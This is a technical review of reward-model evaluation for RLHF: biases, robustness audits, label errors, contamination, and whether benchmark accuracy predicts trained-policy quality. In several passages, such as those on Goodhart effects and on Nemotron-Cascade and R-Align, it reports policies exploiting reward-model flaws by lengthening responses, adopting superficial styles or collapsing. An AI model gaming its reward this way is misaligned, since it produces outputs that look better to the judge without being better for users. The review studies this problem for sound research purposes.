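Mixing responses from different models can also distort comparisons between reward models. Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, or from closely related models. This bias can raise or lower a reward model's benchmark score, depending on which models wrote the correct answers. It matters less when one policy wrote every response.

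Finally, a reward model may prefer the better answer for the wrong reason. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers about mitochondria, where the better one is both more accurate and shorter. A reward model scores it 1.23 and the other −0.92, but the scores do not show whether accuracy or brevity made the difference. The paper instead trains a small classifier on the reward model's internal representation and tests whether it can predict separate labels for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. On the easier of the paper's tests, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model averages 79.6%, but LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, reaches 75.2%. Much of what the classifier finds is therefore available without reward training, and information in the representation does not necessarily affect the score.

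### Small changes to the text

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model's preferences stay the same under changes that should not affect them. It applies ten kinds of change to prompts and response pairs from RM-Bench. Five alter the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five alter the responses through synonyms, extra length, Markdown structure, translation, or translation combined with extra length and structure.

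For each pair, the researchers turn the two scores into a confidence that the chosen response is better, using the Bradley-Terry formula σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). They compute this before and after the change. If Mᵢ and M′ᵢ are the two values for pair i, the drop is Δᵢ = Mᵢ − M′ᵢ, and the effect size is

e = mean(Δ) / std(Δ)

An average drop of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.10, for example, gives an effect size of 0.3.

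The study uses a paired permutation test to check whether a drop could be due to chance. If the change has no systematic effect, each Δᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random B times and recomputes the test statistic, mean(Δ) / (std(Δ)/√N), each time. If c of the B results are at least as large as the observed statistic, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The test doesn't assume that the drops are normally distributed. Since 26 reward models and ten changes make 260 tests, about 13 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The study therefore uses a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects.

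On the chat pairs, 22 of the 26 reward models have a significant drop in confidence under at least one change, and the results table shows more than 100 significant drops. Translation affects 22 models and synonyms affect 20. Even a random web link after the prompt affects 13. Changes to responses generally reduce confidence more than changes to prompts, and the models are much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in Malik and colleagues' table, has significant drops under six of the ten changes.

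A reward model can be stable without being good. A model that gave every pair a confidence of 50% would pass all ten tests, because its confidence would never fall. The test can also flag a harmless change, such as a fall from 99% to 95%, which leaves the order of the pair intact. Replacing words with synonyms can also alter the facts, and a lower score may then be justified. The audit is most useful alongside accuracy, for choosing between reward models that already perform well.

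Zang and colleagues also tested whether audited risk predicted problems in training. They picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used PPO to train two policies with each, one in a clean setting and one with altered prompts and response styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The higher the audited risk, the less often the policy from the altered setting won (rank correlation −0.881). This correlation is strong, but picking models from the two extremes tends to inflate it, and the training prompts came from the same RM-Bench chat data as the audit. GPT-5 compared only policies trained with the same reward model, so the result concerns resistance to noise, not which reward model produces the best policy.

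### Errors in the labels

All of these tests assume that the chosen response really is better. Land and Bikel checked this with item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The probability that model m agrees with the label of item i is

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

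where θₘ is the model's general ability, bᵢ the item's difficulty, aᵢ how sharply the item separates weak from strong models, cᵢ the agreement expected from very weak models, and dᵢ the agreement expected from very strong ones. For a correct label, agreement should rise with ability, even if the item is hard. If the label is wrong, the strongest models should be the ones that disagree with it most.

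Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with dᵢ fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. When dᵢ is 0, the curve falls as ability rises, and they flag the item if this curve fits better. GPT-5.4 weighed arguments from models on both sides and judged that 81% of the 874 flagged items were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

| Benchmark | Most affected part | Other parts |
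|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, 13% flagged | Chat Hard 10%, Safety 4%, Reasoning under 1% |
| RM-Bench | Chat with Hard pairs, 32% | Other chat 13–15%, code 10–12%, safety 5–6%, mathematics 1–3% |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise Instruction Following, 21% | Factuality and Focus 10%, Math 9%, Safety 7% |

Many of the label errors come from the rules used to produce the labels. In one RM-Bench example, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The benchmark's makers condensed the chosen response to a single sentence that restates the task, while the rejected response contains a working program. A reward model that scores the program higher is marked wrong, and the error is counted as style bias. But label errors don't fully explain the low scores. Even if every flagged label on the Hard pairs were wrong, correcting them would add at most about 13 points to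 the older Skywork model's 42.1% accuracy, leaving it close to chance.

Label errors also limit the score a perfect judge can get. If the labels on the 21% of items flagged in Precise Instruction Following are all wrong, a perfect judge would score 79%. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports 81.9%, so there may be little room to measure further improvement in that domain, even though most other models score low.

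The method can fail when strong models share a mistake. It flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, whose expert-written answers Land and Bikel treat as correct. A flag is a reason for a person to recheck the item, and Land and Bikel rechecked every preference item above a stricter threshold.

### Contamination

Reward models may also score well because their training data overlaps with the benchmark. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier model's training data after finding that they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. RewardBench 2 prevented such overlap at first by using unpublished prompts, but the benchmark is now public.

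The audit can help detect the problem without access to the training data. A model that has learned the benchmark will reproduce its wrong labels, which a model that judges quality for itself should often disagree with. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agrees with 78% of the labels that the method flags on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data contained benchmark material or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. It could also have picked up the same labelling habits from elsewhere. They cannot determine which explanation is right because Skywork has not released the data. Until someone can, the model's first place in Malik and colleagues' table is weak evidence that it is the best reward model available.

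### Why accuracy is still useful

Despite these faults, pairwise accuracy tests give more information for the effort than any other test. A run of RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 30 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter one. Developers can therefore check a reward model after every change to its training data, and the domain scores help them locate weaknesses.

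Accuracy is also good for identifying bad models. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on reversed preferences. The worst scored 6.1%, far below chance, and training a policy with it made the policy much worse. Label errors are too few to obscure a failure that large, but they matter far more when the top models are only two points apart.

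## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model

Developers consult accuracy benchmarks mostly to decide which reward model to train on, so Pan and colleagues write that a good benchmark should correlate well with the performance of the trained policy. Critics say that the usual accuracy benchmarks don't. In principle, this is easy to test by training copies of one policy on several reward models, with everything else fixed, and checking whether the more accurate reward models produce better policies. The strong version of the critique is that accuracy and policy performance are unrelated. A weaker version is that accuracy separates bad reward models from decent ones but cannot rank the decent ones.

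Studies usually report a correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman, or rank, correlation compares only the two orderings. Each reward model contributes one point, however many prompts or human votes were used to evaluate it, and training runs are expensive, so the samples are small. With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.95. The choice of reward models also matters, because one model that is much worse than several similar ones can produce a high correlation by itself.

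### A synthetic experiment

Two studies from 2024 tested the claim in very different ways. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different share of the preference labels flipped. Nobody can compute true human preferences, so they treated one model as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, then repeated this with each model as the gold standard. This gives 90 pairs, but they carry much less information than 90 independent trials because they all draw on the same ten models.

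The policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was optimised with best-of-N sampling and, separately, with PPO without a divergence penalty. To measure the outcome, Wen and colleagues compared the gain from the substitute with the gain from training directly on the gold standard:

ratio = (J(substitute-trained) − J(start)) / (J(gold-trained) − J(start))

where J is the average gold score of a policy's responses. If the starting policy scores 2.0, the gold-trained policy 4.0 and the substitute-trained policy 3.5, the ratio is 0.75.

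Accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak but positive, and they found that reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. They also ranked the policies and scored the most accurate reward model's policy by its place, with 1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for a policy that always came second.

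Best-of-N is easier to predict partly because it changes the output so little. For 16 candidates, its divergence from the original policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, is 1.8 however bad the reward model is, whereas PPO without a penalty has no such limit.

Most of the study's attempts to improve the test set helped only a little. When Wen and colleagues used only responses from the policy itself, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The results were mixed, although *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the paper that linked reward variance to faster learning, argues that accuracy can mislead when benchmark responses differ from those the policy writes. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs combined a very good response with a middling one for PPO, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N.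 This makes sense, because PPO pushes the policy towards responses near the top of the range, where the reward model has to tell good from very good.

Matching the subject of the benchmark pairs to that of the prompts helped only with best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, but the advantage disappeared when they held the number of human comparisons constant.

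### Regressional Goodhart effects

Wen and colleagues explain the imperfect link through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. In its simplest form, the regressional Goodhart effect, a reward model's score r is the true quality r* plus independent noise z:

r = r* + z

Picking the highest-scoring response favours good responses, but it also favours ones that the reward model overrated by chance. The chosen response is therefore usually worse than its score suggests, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to do slightly less well in a resit.

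Suppose that quality and noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σᵣ² and σ². Among all responses with score r, the average true quality is then d × r, where

d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

So d is the share of an apparent gain that is real. Accuracy depends on the same two variances. When the reward model compares two random responses, it gets the order wrong only if the noise favours the worse response by more than the difference in quality. Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

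accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

If quality and noise have equal variances, d is 0.5 and accuracy is 75%. A response that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point better than average. About 10% of the apparent gain is real at 60% accuracy, and about 90% is real at 90% accuracy.

If reward models made only random errors, two models with the same accuracy would have the same d, and a developer would need to know only their accuracy. True quality would also rise more slowly than the score during optimisation, but never fall. The experiments contradict both predictions. When one reward model served as the gold standard, stronger best-of-N selection hardly ever lowered the gold score. When another did, stronger selection lowered the gold score for nearly every substitute, including substitutes with similar accuracy. Some errors must therefore be systematic. For example,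 a relationship between length and quality that holds for ordinary responses may break down for extremely long ones. Goodhart's law also covers this kind of error.

The synthetic design probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it is. Randomly flipped labels mostly add noise, but the reward models that developers choose between may have different systematic biases, which a policy can learn to exploit far more easily than random noise.

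### A test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used real reward models and real human judges. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with programmatic checks, and each prompt has 32 responses, all from a single model. The first part has seven metrics and seven domains, and the second has five of each, for a total of 12 metrics and 12 domains.

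To find out which metrics predict how well a trained model performs, researchers used each of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy, meaning the model being trained, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's highest-ranked response became the chosen response, and another from its ranking became the rejected one. The policy was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones without a reinforcement learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and three models that had not been trained this way.

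The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, a gap at which the highest-rated policy would win about 56% of votes against the lowest-rated. The original policy was rated 1178, and four of the nine reward models brought no improvement over it. One of the four, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, was by far the largest reward model in the test and came last.

Frick and colleagues found that plain accuracy on the human preferences best predicted the ratings, with an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. Metrics of how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the data had almost no correlation with the ratings. Errors on individual pairs can cancel out when averaged over a whole language model, but the policy trains on individual pairs. In the part of the benchmark with programmatic checks, mathematics was the most predictive domain. The best metric there was the area under the ROC curve, which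 measures how reliably correct responses score above incorrect ones.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest domains predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the lowest domain scores, the correlation between accuracy and the ratings rose to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any domain during training. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but this is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because the nine reward models were chosen for their high scores on it and so differed little.

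The experiment is good evidence against the strong version of the critique, but the 0.77 overstates how well accuracy predicts the trained model. Most training prompts, the preference benchmark and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark matched the outcome unusually well. Frick and colleagues also compared 74 combinations of metric and domain on only nine reward models, so the best combination is likely to look good partly by chance. DPO used each reward model only once, to label responses from the original policy, so the policy could not search for responses that the reward model overrates, as it could have in PPO or GRPO.

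### RewardBench 2: the importance of lineage

Malik and colleagues ran their best-of-N and PPO experiments on the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the best-of-N experiment, each of the 113 reward models selected from 16 of the policy's answers to each prompt in seven standard tests. This experiment gave the correlation of 0.87. Accuracy in the Factuality domain was the most predictive, and accuracy in the Math domain predicted results in both mathematics and coding.

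The conditions favoured finding a strong relationship, because the reward models covered a wide range of scores and Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak policy. They had tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish. A developer with a strong policy may therefore see a weaker relationship.

For the PPO test, they trained the policy on 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by origin.

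| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

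The reward models in the last row have the best scores on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N sampling, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy and differs from it only in later training. Two reward models were trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, but one started from Tulu and the other from Llama. The Llama-based one scored higher on the benchmark (72.9 against 67.9) but led to a worse policy (54.5 against 60.4). The gap remained when Malik and colleagues used a smaller divergence penalty. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

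Across all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, calculated from the paper's figures. Without the worst reward model, it drops to 0.21. Among the nine decent reward models in the first row, it is −0.26, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points, so the negative sign means little. This fits the weaker version of the critique almost exactly. Accuracy distinguished the bad reward models from the decent ones, but a 19-point difference in accuracy among the decent ones made no visible difference to the policy.

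Other benchmarks were no better at predicting PPO results. The Llama-based reward models had the three highest scores on each of RewardBench, RM-Bench and the part of PPE with programmatic checks. Human-preference accuracy on PPE, which was the best predictor in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, correlated at only about 0.12 with PPO results among the nine decent models.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training runs for each reward model, which hides any decline later in training. They also used only one starting policy, so they couldn't test whether Llama-based reward models would do better with a Llama policy. The low results for those three reward models may come from the mismatch with the policy or from some other property of the models.

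*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores broadly followed the quality of the reward models, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. The reward model's size was a better guide. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy was about 3% more accurate on a mathematics competition.

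### R-Align: checking the judge's reasons

Unlike a bare score, a generative judge's written explanation can reveal when it picked the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user upset about freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers a sympathetic response to a clinical one, but explains that the sympathetic response's bulleted list is easier to scan. If training rewards such verdicts, the policy may learn to write lists.

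Lai and colleagues therefore score the explanation as well as the verdict. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the judge's explanation with a reference explanation in three steps. It first extracts the decisive reasons from the reference, then checks whether the judge named them, and finally marks the explanation as matching or not. Two measures follow:

- Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose explanation doesn't match.
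- The fidelity score, or F-Score, is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation. It equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have nearly the same accuracy, 74.1% and 74.7%. But spurious correctness is 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, so their F-Scores are 44.5% and 30.6%. The researchers used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. Each policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its response to a fixed reference response and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

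Across seven judges, the policies' average result on eight benchmarks had a correlation of 0.366 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with the F-Score. This difference depends heavily on the collapse with RRM-32B. The table shows the reported correlations beside those for the other six judges, calculated from the paper's results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | F-Score, seven judges | Accuracy, six judges | F-Score, six judges |
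|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-Score still predicts better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks useless. RRM-32B shouldn't simply be ignored, because a collapse is what a developer most wants to predict. But one collapse isn't enough to show that spurious correctness caused it, or that a judge with a similar score would cause another.

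The other six judges aren't independent either. They are the original Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, a version of each trained for correct verdicts, and a version of each trained for correct verdicts with matching explanations. The third version of each model learned from Gemini's reference explanations and produced a better policy than the other two. This may be because its reasons were better, as Lai and colleagues argue, or because it learned other things from a stronger model. A fairer test would use judges from many developers, none trained on the F-Score's criterion.

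The measure also depends on Gemini, which wrote the references and decided what matched them. On RewardBench 2 and PPE, it wrote them after seeing which response the label favoured, so it would give a reason even when the label was wrong. Gemini has the lowest spurious correctness of any judge in the comparison (5.6% on HelpSteer3), perhaps partly because it was being compared with its own references. People checked its matching decisions on 53 examples and mostly agreed (an F1 score of 0.90). Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid explanations, but they think this matters little in practice because strong models tend to agree with the references.

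Another reason for some caution is that the outcome measure is an average, which can rise even when results in some areas fall. In the best run, the policy's average rose from 53.9 to 61.7, but almost all of the gain came from three tests of chat and general assistance. Its results in mathematics, science and coding fell slightly.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can recognise what suits a particular user. Each pair of responses has one written to meet that user's criteria and one written to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality, but on the user's criteria the first kind averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

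To compare the benchmark with two earlier personalised ones, the researchers applied six scalar reward models to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, using both best-of-16 sampling and PPO without a divergence penalty. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then graded the responses against each user's criteria. The table gives the rank correlation between the reward models' scores on each benchmark and the graded results.

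| Benchmark | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six can change the rank correlation by up to 0.29, which is more than the new benchmark's lead over the better of its rivals in either column. The paper's narrow confidence intervals reflect uncertainty in each reward model's accuracy over about a thousand pairs, not the uncertainty that comes from having only six reward models.

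One reward model again largely determines the correlation, this time by lowering it. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six, at about 54%, yet it produced the second-best policy in both settings. Without it, the rank correlation for PPO would be 0.9. The researchers also report that their benchmark scores 0.93 for PPO on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. This score is high mainly because the most accurate reward model, InternLM2-7B, also produced the best policy.

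The PPO runs were unstable as well. The starting policy averaged 0.136, and two of the six trained policies ended below that. The policy trained with the InternLM2-20B reward model scored below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas. The policy was tiny and nothing kept it near its starting point, so the experiment may have measured how hard each reward model was to exploit more than how well it captured users' preferences. The main benchmark test didn't include users' profiles in the reward models' input, so the models could recognise personal preferences only where these overlapped with general ones.

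### Common findings and differences in set-up

The five studies differ in almost every part of their design. The correlations below are between benchmark accuracy and the result of training. The figure for Malik and colleagues is calculated from their results.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Training | Outcome measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO, no penalty | A reward model treated as gold | 0.64 |
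| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO with penalty | Nine tasks | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Qwen3-8B | PPO with length limit | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO, no penalty | Judge with user criteria | 0.37 (rank) |

None of the studies finds a negative relationship overall, so the strong version of the critique is probably wrong. But in all four studies that used PPO, some reward models with similar accuracy produced clearly different policies. This can't be due to a quirk of one benchmark or policy, because it happened with random label noise, mismatched lineages, generative judges and personalised preferences.

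Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical reason. Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but the effect of an error on training depends on the policy. In the simplest case they analyse, the push that training gives to response y is

push(y) = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes therefore has little effect. An error can even help. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 60%, an excellent one worth 1 with probability 5%, and worthless ones the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.35, so the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.09 and the excellent one only 0.03. Training will at first concentrate on mediocrity. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, its push becomes −0.03 and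 that of the excellent answer rises to almost 0.05. The reward model has become less accurate, and the policy improves faster.

The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model. Shang and colleagues used it to design versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted versions usually correlated better with results after RLHF than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

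Differences in the size of the correlation are much harder to interpret. They partly reflect how widely the reward models in each study varied in accuracy. Malik and colleagues included models trained on reversed preferences, which raised the correlation, while Lai and colleagues' judges all scored between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3. The training method may also contribute, since DPO in Frick and colleagues' experiment gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than PPO without a penalty. The studies also measured outcomes differently, and human voters may like a style that doesn't improve scores on a mathematics test.

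The lineage effect may also depend on the set-up. InternLM2-7B comes from a different model family than any of the policies, but it raised a Llama policy's rating by 26 points under DPO and produced the best personalised Qwen policy under PPO, so mismatched lineage doesn't always ruin training. No study has yet varied the policy, the reward model's lineage and the algorithm independently, and none of the five studies used group-relative training or agent tasks.

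## Ranking and spread within a group of attempts

Group-relative training needs a reward model that ranks a policy's attempts at a prompt correctly and gives them scores that differ by more than the model's noise. Pairwise accuracy measures only the ranking, so researchers have proposed other measures for the spread of the scores and for the advantages computed from them.

### Reward variance

The theoretical argument for measuring spread comes from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, in which Razin, Wang and colleagues study how quickly a policy improves. They define the reward variance for a prompt as

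V = average of (r(y) − r̄)²

where y is a response sampled from the policy, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. V also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Responses that the policy almost never writes contribute almost nothing, so the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low variance with another.

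The main theorem sets a minimum on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. The minimum applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's own scores, however accurate the reward model is. Low variance slows training because it shrinks the gradient that training follows, which describes how the average reward changes with each of the policy's parameters. Razin and colleagues also prove that low variance stops the gradient from growing quickly, which rules out a slow start followed by a sudden improvement.

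A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, because it may rank every possible response correctly but give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. A reward model that misorders almost every pair can train the policy quickly if it scores one excellent response far above everything else and the policy already writes that response occasionally. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because an inaccurate reward model is usually easier to exploit. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

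The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The theorem about training time applies to ordinary language models, but the comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes a much simpler policy, with a separate parameter for every possible response.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from the public preference data set UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback's. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale so that the variances are comparable.

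| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

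The squeezed version of ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, at 0.94. There were only six reward models, and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

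A second experiment, with four public reward models, shows that high variance alone doesn't make a reward model good either. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every starting policy, and its scores rose the most in training, but the gold reward didn't rise to match. The starting policy also affected which reward model produced the best policy.

These experiments used RLOO, which compares each attempt's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO. But GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which cancels out the scale of the scores, so low variance can't be the whole explanation there. Low variance hurts GRPO when the scores are exactly tied, or when the gaps between them shrink but the noise doesn't.

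### Noise and the sign of an advantage

A simple model of a noisy judge makes this precise. Suppose that the judge's score is a times the gold reward, plus a constant, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The factor a is the judge's sensitivity: with a = 0.5, the judge sees every gap as half its true size. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between attempts, the probability that an attempt's advantage has the correct sign is

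P(correct sign) = Φ( a|d| / (σ√(1 − 1/G)) )

where d is the distance between the attempt's gold reward and the group's average, G is the number of attempts, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Halving a and σ together changes nothing, so what counts is the size of the gaps relative to the noise.

If four attempts have gold rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.0, their average is 0.5, so the best and worst are 0.5 away from it and the middle two are 0.1 away. With a = 1 and σ = 0.1, the judge gets the sign right almost always for the best and worst attempts and 88% of the time for each of the middle two. If the judge halves the gaps but is just as noisy, the 88% falls to 72%.

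Sampling more attempts per prompt doesn't solve this problem, because each attempt's score is still noisy. Scoring every attempt four times and averaging the results halves the noise, which raises the 88% to 99% but takes four times as much scoring compute. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) tested directly whether advantages with the wrong sign damage training. Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight attempts per prompt, and reversed the sign of a randomly chosen fraction of the advantages. The policy's final accuracy fell as Kim reversed more signs, and reversing 5% of them lowered it by about 4%.

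This is good evidence that wrong signs cause harm, but a judge's errors may not cause the same amount. Kim's reversals affected large and small advantages alike, whereas a noisy judge mostly reverses small ones, which have less effect on the policy. A biased judge could do more harm than random reversals because it repeatedly makes the same mistake, which the policy can learn to exploit.

Most of Kim's paper is about sign errors that occur even when the rewards are correct. In a small group, one unusually good attempt can raise the average so much that an ordinary attempt gets a negative advantage, although it would have had a positive one in a larger group. Kim therefore compares attempts with the group's median instead of its mean. With two attempts contributing to each update, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. With eight, the gain was only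 1.2 points. The rewards came from programmatic checks, so these results don't show that a median would correct for a poor judge, but they are a reason to test a judge with the group size planned for training.

### AgentOmnia's five measures

In *AgentOmnia*, Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2026) describe how a team at Huawei Cloud trained a language model to carry out tasks with tools. They argue that ordinary accuracy and mean absolute error can hide the errors that matter most in group-relative training, and propose five measures for choosing a reward model. The measures require several attempts at each prompt, with a gold mark for every criterion of every attempt. Each measure has a maximum of 1.

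Criterion accuracy starts from the observation that reward models often do well on basic criteria, such as correct formatting, and badly on advanced ones, such as complex rules of procedure. Basic criteria can be so numerous that they dominate the average. Jiang and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately for each group and combine the two with a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. With equal weights, it is

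C_accuracy = 2 × basic × advanced / (basic + advanced)

If a judge is right on 95% of basic criteria and 60% of advanced ones, and four-fifths of the criteria are basic, its ordinary accuracy is 88% but its balanced score is 0.74.

Ranking uses Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties. For each prompt, the tester goes through all pairs of attempts and computes

τ = (S − D) / √((S + D + T_gold)(S + D + T_judge))

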